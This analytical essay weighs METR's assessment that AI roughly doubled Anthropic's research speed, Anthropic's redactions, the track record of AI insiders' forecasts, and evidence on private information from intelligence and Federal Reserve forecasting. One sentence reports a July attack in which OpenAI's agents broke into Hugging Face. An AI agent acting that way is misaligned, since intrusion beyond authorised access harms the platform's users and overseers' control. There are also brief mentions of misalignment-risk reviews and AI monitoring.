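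The graphs that dprkay redrew suggest that the acceleration is real but somewhat smaller than METR's main estimate. With the smaller Sonnet models left out, the scores fit a jump at Mythos followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. An outsider would have learned very little from those two scores, but much more from those of the newest unreleased models.

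| Estimated speedup | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis of AECI scores, with unreleased models | Bot Mutiny |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | Brinsa |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | Bot Mutiny |
| About 1.7 | Anthropic's earlier estimate, from a system card | Mowshowitz |
| 1.63, after a jump | dprkay's trend lines, without Sonnet models | dprkay |
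| About 2 (1.3 or 3 no surprise) | METR's overall judgement, with redacted evidence | Bot Mutiny |

Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, which also suggests a lasting change. Three models are not many, and a company chooses which ones to finish and when, but progress at the old rate would have added only about 4 points, and even the trend of 29 points a year would have added only about 7.

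METR's tests of public models point in the same direction but don't give an equivalent figure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published two weeks after the assessment, found that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Outsiders could therefore have learned from released models that progress was fast. The private data was more useful for judging whether it would stay fast and what was causing it.

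Outsiders cannot judge how much the redacted evidence added. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was free to publish. That may be true for the role of AI, where Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. But the additional evidence does not seem to have narrowed METR's estimate of the speed. The range that would not have surprised the team, 1.3 to 3, is a little wider than the interval from the benchmark scores alone.

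### The two versions of the August risk report

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on automated research. It had access to a private version, so it could compare that with the public one. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

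Anthropic was less sure in the private version. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of the company's main measures, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

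Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, but readers could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97. The difference mattered because Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning sign. METR thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had objected that Anthropic's February argument missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. By August, that possibility had become the main issue.

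In this case the public version sounded less alarming than the private one. Outsiders often suspect AI companies of exaggerating, and anyone who discounted the public version for that reason would have ended up further from what the company believed.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on when growing risks require more safeguards, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. But the answer depends partly on the comparison period. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had sustained a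 faster rate earlier, a doubling of METR's baseline would fall short of the threshold.

### Who changed their mind

The best test of the private evidence is whether it persuades people who did not already believe the conclusion. METR's team seems to qualify, since Mowshowitz writes that its members did not expect a substantial acceleration. After eleven weeks with the data, most of them thought that progress had roughly doubled. This is good evidence that insiders' forecasts reflect something in the data and not just company culture.

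The test is imperfect because METR is based in Berkeley, close to the companies it studies, and its staff already took rapid AI progress seriously enough to make careers of measuring it. They also spent those weeks interviewing people who believed in the acceleration. A team of economists or sceptical academics would have been more independent, but would have needed longer to understand the material.

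Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. METR's central estimate is far above that, even if only 80% of the acceleration came from AI. But METR also said that a figure as low as 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, would not surprise it, so its assessment made his forecast look unlikely but did not rule it out.

Cotra made one of the largest changes, calling the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra ranked it well above the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year. But Cotra had not seen the unredacted version either and was deferring to colleagues who had studied Anthropic's evidence. Cotra had good reason to defer, knowing METR's people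 and methods, but someone who then defers to Cotra gains no further evidence about the redacted material.

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies intelligence explosions, moved strongly towards thinking that AI would soon fully automate AI research. AI was already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He moved only moderately towards thinking that progress would then keep accelerating into an intelligence explosion.

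An explosion requires a feedback loop strong enough to speed up even without more computing power. The loop has three links: more capable models must supply more research labour, that labour must add to total research effort, and that effort must produce still more capable models. Davidson thought METR's findings made the first link look much stronger, because a moderate rise in capability had brought a large rise in useful labour. He thought the third link looked a little stronger too.

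A shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back at the second link. Davidson noted that labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting that limit. This counts against economists who think one scarce input holds back everything else, but the limit could still appear later, which Davidson had always found the more plausible version of the objection. Some methods may also work only in larger models, and researchers could not discover those without larger training runs.

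METR reported seeing no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This may be its most important finding for forecasting take-off, but it is also one of the hardest to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Mowshowitz had expected most of this and changed his views only slightly, towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks. People disagree about whether the assessment was news partly because they started with different expectations. The outside evaluators broadly agreed with the insiders' testimony, so people who had discounted that testimony learned much more than people who had already accepted it. The doubters also had some reason to give the insiders' next warning more weight.

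That additional trust should not extend to everything insiders say. METR's assessment supports their claim that research had become faster at one company, but it contains no comparable data for OpenAI or Google. METR also did not publish forecasts for future models, which are the subject of most of the insiders' forecasts.

### What Anthropic held back

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence but cannot check whether METR interpreted it well. This gap is serious because both METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to put the evidence together, and another team might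 have settled on 1.4 from the same figures.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions on X. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

Anthropic's reason has some merit, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could make the danger worse. But the same argument would justify withholding almost any good evidence of acceleration, since the best evidence is likely to be about what works. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to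 companies. That gives METR a reason to hold back, although it did criticise the redactions.

Companies don't always redact this much. In the spring pilot, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. But that study was about the risk from misaligned agents, and the speed of research is probably a more valuable secret. Withheld evidence can also count against the company. In its October review of misalignment risk, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version.

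Three weeks before the assessment came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company wrote that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see that information and share their evidence and conclusions. In November, the public got the conclusions but little of the most informative evidence.

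A committee of the British parliament tried to see the rest. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted assessment or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

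## How good have company insiders' forecasts been?

METR could check what Anthropic's staff said about the present speed of research because the data already existed. Forecasts have to be judged by how earlier ones turned out, and a fair score needs four things:

1. The forecaster made the statement in public on a known date.
2. The wording settled in advance what would count as success.
3. Someone other than the forecaster judges the result.
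4. An outsider forecast the same thing at about the same time.

Private access has improved insiders' forecasts only if they do better than informed outsiders. If an insider correctly predicts that coding models will improve next year, anyone who had followed the public trend would have made the same prediction.

Forecasts can be compared more exactly when they include probabilities. If one forecaster gave probability *p* to what happened and another gave it *q*, the first is ahead by log₂(*p*/*q*) bits. A one-bit lead means the first forecaster gave the true outcome twice the probability. Company leaders seldom state probabilities, so a scorer often has to guess what probability they meant by "we expect" or "may".

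### The forecasts on record

Three sets of statements are specific enough to test. Amodei made several forecasts in a public interview on 10 March 2025 (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Anthropic (2025) sent the US government its recommendations for a national AI plan on 6 March and also summarised them on its website. OpenAI's leaders set two dates in a livestream that October, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025).

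| Forecast or goal | Made | Due | Who has judged it | State in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of "the code" | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Amodei and outsiders | Missed the date | Council on Foreign Relations |
| AI "may" write essentially all of the code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Nobody formally | Over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Council on Foreign Relations |
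| Anthropic's models "may" reach its third safety level, ASL-3 | March 2025 | December 2025 | Anthropic | Met | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Nobody yet | Open | Anthropic |
| Training one frontier model takes about 5 gigawatts | March 2025 | 2027 | Nobody yet | Open, but looks too high | Anthropic |
| Automated AI research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | OpenAI | Declared met | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
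| Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Nobody yet | Open | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |

None of these forecasts meets all four conditions. The forecast of powerful AI comes closest, because an outsider later specified a test for it and gave a competing probability.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, the forecast was clearly wrong. When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but both figures are far below 90%.

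The most charitable reading of Amodei's forecast is that he meant Anthropic's code. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Ryan Greenblatt graded the forecast that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, drawing partly on private conversations with employees. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code, and closer to 90% if single-use scripts were counted. Also in October, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code unit told NPR that Claude Code wrote "most code" but would not give a percentage (Michigan Public, 2025).

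Anthropic's figure for May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, was over 80%. Its tracking misses some of the lines Claude writes, so the true share may have reached 90% by then. That would fit Greenblatt's estimate that the milestone would take 9 to 15 months instead of 3 to 6.

Some sceptics had expected a much worse result. The blog Daring Fireball had saved the forecast for a year in order to mock it, but its post *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines by March 2026. The post still objected that much of this code belonged to software nobody would otherwise have written. So a reader who dismissed Amodei's forecast in March 2025 would have been right about September but possibly quite wrong about the following spring.

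Greenblatt also tried to score Amodei's failed forecast. He read Amodei as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for failure. Someone who gave failure an 80% chance would outscore Amodei by log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits. Greenblatt guessed that he would have outscored Amodei by a little over one bit, but he had not written down a probability in advance, so his score fails the fourth condition.

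Greenblatt was more troubled by what Amodei said afterwards. In Patel's early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that the forecast had "happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic. He called it a very weak criterion and said people had wrongly heard him predict the loss of 90% of software engineers. Greenblatt advised believing Anthropic's precise claims in system cards, where more checks prevent errors, and putting little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even about the company's own code.

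### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic has stated its best-known forecast with varying degrees of confidence. Its website said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and attributed this to an essay by Amodei, but in the essay he wrote only that such AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In the document it sent to the government, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also stated without qualification that it would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. In an interview that week, Amodei said he was 70% or 80% confident in a range of two to perhaps four years.

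If powerful AI arrives in mid-2028, the website's forecast will have been wrong and the administration forecast right. The sentence that uses "could" will be hard to fault whatever happens.

Anthropic defines powerful AI as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, works alone for days or weeks, uses any software a person can, and controls laboratory equipment. In November 2025, Greenblatt turned this definition into a test of the company's forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He argued that such a system could carry out AI research with virtually no human help, and could also do most other remote research and white-collar work. The forecast would be false if AI obviously could do none of these things by the start of July 2027. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and put his own at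 6%.

The evidence so far is mixed. A model that has proved the Riemann hypothesis easily meets the mathematical part of the definition. But METR found in October that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Greenblatt also worked out what 2026 should look like if Anthropic was right. He compressed the timeline of the *AI 2027* scenario to about 60% of its length, so that it ended with powerful AI in March 2027. On that timeline, research engineers would be 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and about five times as fast in September, and AI would fully automate their work by December. Greenblatt himself expected them to be only about 1.75 times as fast by the end of the year.

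His later estimate for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were using by March, was 1.75 for research engineering. On that estimate, Anthropic's engineers reached in spring the speed he had expected in December, which was almost exactly what the company's forecast required. The later milestones look harder to defend. By September, the compressed timeline had AI completing most engineering tasks that take a person many months. OpenAI's agents still needed human help with most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed, although this figure comes from a different company and covers several months.

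The outcome will be more informative if Anthropic turns out to be right. With Anthropic at 50% and Greenblatt at 6%, success would favour Anthropic's forecast by 0.50/0.06, or about 8 to 1. Failure would favour Greenblatt's by only 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9 to 1. Greenblatt likewise says that one failure should not count heavily against the people who made the forecast, because a well-calibrated 50% forecast fails half the time.

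Anthropic's forecast about electricity is less famous and looks weaker. The company projected that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts by 2027, and asked the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry. It had the best data on this question, but also a reason to aim high. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. Five gigawatts would run about 3.6 million H100s, which could do 10^26 operations in less than a day. Kaplan has since disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations in total. The largest models may have used more, and 2027 has not begun, but the scale of training would have to jump enormously for the projection to come true.

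### OpenAI marks its own work

OpenAI called its two dates goals, and its chief scientist, Pachocki, said that the company "may be quite wrong" about them. A goal differs from most forecasts because the company can put more staff and chips behind it and can decide when to announce success. Meeting one on time shows that managers understood their own project, which is useful but narrow inside knowledge.

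On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the first goal met "according to our measurements". Its definition of a research intern covers well-defined tasks that can take a skilled researcher a few days, but does not specify a required success rate. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at real tasks, and OpenAI's published rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported the achievement but noted that high-level planning was still a minimal share of the work researchers handed over. None of this refutes OpenAI's claim, since human interns need supervision too, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

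As a rough comparison, Greenblatt predicted in a November 2025 post that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a company engineer a full working day. If by September 2026 OpenAI's agents were reliably doing tasks that take several days, the insiders' goal was more accurate than his prediction, but if they managed such tasks only occasionally, both may have been about right. OpenAI reports "strong progress" toward the automated researcher due in March 2028, but Greenblatt wrote that most of his doubts about Anthropic's date also apply to that goal.

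### What surprised the insiders

ChatGPT's success surprised both its builders and Buck Shlegeris, who had already talked to similar chatbots, so hands-on experience did not help much in predicting the public's response. Amodei similarly said in the March 2025 interview that developers don't truly know what models can do until "they're deployed to a million people". Better evidence on such questions becomes available after release, when outsiders can see it too.

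DeepSeek-V3 seems to have surprised most staff at American companies too, but two months after the panic over DeepSeek, Amodei told an audience that its costs were "nothing unusual" and lay on a curve his company already knew. Both accounts may be true, since the fall in costs could have been on trend even if the company that achieved it was a surprise. Amodei did say it worried him that a Chinese company could now match American engineering. But he fitted DeepSeek's costs to the curve after the event, so this shouldn't count as a successful forecast.

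In early 2026, Amodei said that AI had improved about as he had expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he was not sure he would have predicted the specific direction of code. An error of that size is small in a ten-year forecast, but it can be as long as the whole forecast when an insider says that powerful AI is two years away.

Insiders have also known of disappointments that the public didn't know about. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project cites a report that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a broadly deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. The group says outsiders generally guessed this but could not confirm it. The losses OpenAI published in November 2026 are consistent with the report, since they barely improved before 2026. An outsider who deferred to OpenAI's public optimism in 2025 would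 not have learned of the problem, but might have from the staff's private forecasts.

Former insiders have also made clear mistakes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that open models would fall far behind as companies guarded their algorithmic secrets. Two years later, the best open models were only about four months behind the best closed models that had been released.

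### How outsiders did

The best record of outside forecasts for 2025 is a survey of 421 people, which Epoch AI analysed after the year ended. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. As a group, they were much more bullish than the general public but had no special access.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
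|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55%, then 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

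The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one, and too low wherever it missed by a wide margin. Some forecasters underestimated Cybench scores because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish alarming cybersecurity results. Company staff would have known more about whether that was true.

Up-to-date data would have removed about 40% of the error in the survey's median revenue forecast. OpenAI's part of the survey's starting figure came from August 2024, and by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold, and access to the companies' accounts would not necessarily have corrected that.

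The panel also underestimated how soon biological risk would rise. Its median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. Amodei had said in March that Anthropic's models "may" reach ASL-3 that year, the level at which a model could help an unskilled person with weapons work that would otherwise take something like a doctorate in virology. Anthropic moved to ASL-3 in 2025. This is probably the best example of an insider foreseeing a near-term capability that a panel of outsiders doubted. However, Amodei committed himself to very little by saying "may", the two companies used different thresholds, and each decided for itself when it had crossed its own.

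*AI 2027* also graded itself, but it used dated predictions and showed its working in a public spreadsheet. Its early 2026 self-assessment put progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the pace it had described. Benchmark scores and AI's contribution to research were behind schedule, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. By the summer, it had raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%.

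During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, pushed his median forecast for AI that can take over coding back to late 2029, and Eli Lifland pushed his back to early 2032. These dates come from FutureSearch, which had contributed the most cautious of the original forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. As far as anyone could tell, Anthropic kept to its forecast throughout 2025. It deserves some credit for that if its staff foresaw the acceleration, but a company that never revised its forecasts would have looked the same.

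Greenblatt underestimated AI progress in at least two respects. In November 2025, the trend in METR's tests implied that AI would manage 16-hour tasks about half the time by the end of 2026. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview had already reached "at least" 16 hours. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt acknowledged a larger error. He had expected AI to handle easy-to-check programming tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but the factor seemed to be around 20. METR's team also had not expected the acceleration it found inside Anthropic.

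### What a record this short can show

The annual State of AI Report, written by outsiders, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its rate of full hits is 48%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way from chance alone. Only three of the insiders' firmer statements have come due: the 90% forecast, ASL-3 and the research intern. With three, the margin is more than 50 points, so we can learn almost nothing from their hit rate. Intelligence agencies and central banks have much longer records of forecasting with private information.

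The individual cases are more useful than the total. Insiders were right each time about the direction of near-term capability, and they were ahead of outsiders on biological risk and perhaps on the research intern. They were less good at timing, even for a statistic about their own company's code. Their dates for self-improvement haven't arrived, so nobody can yet say whether they are better or worse at those. We can't assume that their near-term skill carries over. In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the one-year questions than people who expected them later, which suggests that accuracy over one year is weak evidence of who is right over five.

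Correcting insiders' dates for their earlier miss is little better than guessing, because the correction rests on one forecast. The 90% milestone took roughly two to three times as long as Amodei's central estimate. Stretching Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI in the same proportion would move it from early 2027 to between 2029 and 2031. Since that miss, the forecasters who have had to move their dates earlier have mostly been cautious outsiders.

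Two shorter-term forecasts will help test insiders' accuracy. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic said it expected Claude's code to be better than its engineers' code within the year, and that AI could become able to do tasks that take a skilled person days during 2026. Only Anthropic's staff can judge the first forecast. METR could judge the second, but it had already said that Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

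## Do people with secret information forecast better in other fields?

Few of the AI companies' forecasts have come due, so it is too early to tell whether private access made them more accurate. In other fields, researchers have scored thousands of forecasts and share trades by people with private information, and psychologists have studied how well people predict the progress of their own projects.

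### Intelligence analysts against amateurs

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on world politics. Five teams gave probabilities for hundreds of events, mostly between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of amateur volunteers online, and each year it put the most accurate 2%, its "superforecasters", into teams. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and described the group as above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

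People often say that these amateurs beat intelligence analysts with classified information by 30%. The figure goes back to *More Chatter Than Needed*, a David Ignatius column in The Washington Post (1 November 2013). Ignatius wrote that, according to an unnamed participant in the project, secret intercepts did not necessarily improve forecasts. He also wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average for analysts who could read the intercepts. He cited no study. A New Hampshire Public Radio story (2014) helped spread the claim.

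Later writers attributed the figure to a comparison by IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and co-authors. The comparison covered 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the forecasting company Good Judgment, note that fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when the column appeared. They suggest that Ignatius may have seen results from the year before, but they do not know what he was shown.

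Goldstein and co-authors set the project's forecasts against a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Analysts with classified access bought and sold shares that paid out if an event happened, so the price of a share served as the market's probability. The tournament's measure of error was the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

2(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The project's best method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market scored 0.23, so the amateurs' error was about 35% lower.

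In a critical review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin attribute part of the gap to how the project combined its forecasts. Its best method gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. One common formula for this replaces *p* with *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which turns 70% into about 84%. The reasoning is that if several people reach 70% from different evidence, the combined evidence justifies more than 70%. This adjustment lowers the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.05 if the event happens but raises it from 0.98 to 1.43 if it doesn't, so the method helps only if the group was too cautious to begin with.

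The amateurs' lead disappeared with other methods. The project's own prediction market was about as accurate as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the amateurs' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein and co-authors had also picked the project's best method after seeing the results, though they replied that several other methods came within 2% of it.

The best method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, so the comparison also didn't isolate the superforecasters. Yet Mellers and colleagues cited it in a 2017 paper as showing that superforecasters had beaten the analysts by roughly 30%. The nearest substitute comes from the year after the comparison, when the project gave superforecasters their own market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report no statistically significant difference between that market and the method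 that had beaten the analysts.

It is also unclear how much relevant secret information the analysts had. In a comment on the review, Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, noted that analysts tend to specialise. An expert on the Horn of Africa may have been trading on the price of the rouble. A classified market also has few participants, which makes its prices less reliable. Better evidence is scarce because the agencies did not systematically score their own estimates, as Friedman and Zeckhauser complained in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*.

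The analysts may even have relied too heavily on mediocre intercepts because they were secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports experiments on foreign policy decisions in which people gave secret information more weight than public information and inferred that it was of higher quality.

The comparison therefore shows that a well-organised crowd using public information can match or beat a less well-organised crowd with secrets. It does not show that secrets are useless to specialists answering questions in their own field, which is closer to the position of AI company staff. But it suggests that skill can make up for a lot of missing information. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.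 On those questions, skill outweighed 200 days of extra news, whereas Shlegeris put the advantage from AI company staff's private information at about 75 days. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because a day of AI news may be more informative than a day of geopolitical news.

### The Federal Reserve and commercial forecasters

The strongest evidence that insiders can forecast better comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Before each meeting on interest rates, its staff forecast inflation and economic growth in a document called the Green Book. The Fed keeps these forecasts secret for five years and then publishes them, so economists can compare them with commercial forecasts made at the same time.

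Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, asked whether a commercial forecaster would have gained by seeing the Fed's figures. Their method, set out in a 1996 working paper, was to estimate

actual inflation − commercial forecast = α + β × (Fed forecast − commercial forecast)

Suppose a commercial forecaster expects inflation of 3% and the Fed expects 4%. If β is 0, the Fed's figure is no help. If β is 1 and α is close to 0, inflation will be 4% on average, and the commercial forecaster should adopt the Fed's figure. For forecasts beyond the current quarter, made between the late 1960s and 1991, the estimates of β were typically between 1 and 1.5, so commercial forecasters would have done best to defer completely to the Fed on inflation.

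Christina and David Romer then asked where the advantage came from. Early access to statistics could not explain it, because the Fed received most figures only a few days before the public, and its forecasts remained useful even when they were a month older than the commercial ones. They also doubted that staff were using knowledge of the Fed's plans. If staff had forecast high inflation because they knew that interest rates were about to be cut, cuts should have followed those forecasts, but rises tended to follow instead. Romer and Romer concluded that the staff were probably just better at interpreting information, helped by far greater resources than any commercial forecaster had, which would make them mainly analyst-experts in Hall's terms.

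Commercial forecasters did defer to the Fed to some extent, by watching what it did. When the Fed raised its target interest rate by one percentage point, its forecast of inflation for the coming year was on average about a quarter of a point above theirs. They responded by raising their forecasts 0.1 to 0.2 points, slightly less than the evidence justified.

The economist Christopher Sims largely confirmed these results with data up to 1995. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, extended the data to 2001 and found that much of the Fed's advantage had disappeared. They predicted actual inflation from the Fed's forecast and the median commercial forecast together, and the table shows how much weight the Fed's forecast received.

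| Quarters ahead | Weight on the Fed's inflation forecast, 1974–1991 | Weight, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current quarter) | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 0.45 (not statistically significant) |
| 4 | 1.57 | 0.28 (not statistically significant) |

The Fed's forecasts of economic growth did worse. In the later period, the squared error of its year-ahead forecasts was 29% larger than that of simply predicting that growth would equal its past average. The commercial forecasters' squared error was 6% larger than that of the same simple prediction.

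The result for inflation is less clear than it looks in the table. In D'Agostino and Whelan's figures, the Fed's squared error in forecasting inflation a year ahead was still about a third smaller than the commercial forecasters' between 1992 and 2001. Those ten years were calm, so there was little to predict, and any remaining advantage would be hard to detect.

D'Agostino and Whelan's explanation also challenges the Romers'. If the Fed's lead had come entirely from its large and skilled staff, it should have lasted at every horizon. In the 1990s, however, the Fed began to announce its interest rate decisions and to state its commitment to low inflation more openly. Before then, its staff may have had a better idea than outsiders of how much inflation the policymakers would tolerate. Whelan had worked on the Fed's price forecasts, so he was not a hostile outsider.

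Like the Fed, an AI company makes some of the decisions that determine whether its forecasts come true. As the company publishes more, its insiders' advantage could shrink like the Fed's. But AI companies have not yet released decades of dated internal forecasts for outsiders to score.

### People who know their own project best

Someone running a project knows its plan, its problems and the people working on it. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested whether this knowledge helps people predict when they will finish. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks took longer.

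In the best-known result, summarised in Changing Minds' *Planning Fallacy*, students predicted that they would finish a thesis in 33.9 days on average but took 55.5 days, which is 64% longer. In another study, described in lecture slides by Brunnermeier and colleagues (2008), more than a hundred psychology students chose two tasks they expected to complete within the next week and predicted when they would finish them. Buehler and colleagues found that predictions were too optimistic for both academic and everyday tasks.

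They traced the error to how people made their predictions. Students imagined carrying out their plan step by step and paid little attention to how long their earlier work had taken. The students also explained past delays in ways that made them seem irrelevant. Someone whose last essay was late because a laptop broke may treat that as bad luck and allow no time for problems with the next one.

People did not underestimate how long others would take. Observers can't picture someone else's plan in as much detail as their own, so they rely more on that person's record. This does not make observers accurate, because someone who always guessed twice the true time would never underestimate either.

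Later researchers found the same optimism in many personal, academic and work-related tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a paper on whether planning backwards from the deadline reduces it. But some of the overrun may come from how people work rather than how they forecast. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that people also spread their effort badly, doing much of the work at the end or missing the deadline. A student who predicted 34 days may have correctly judged how long the thesis could take but started later than they expected.

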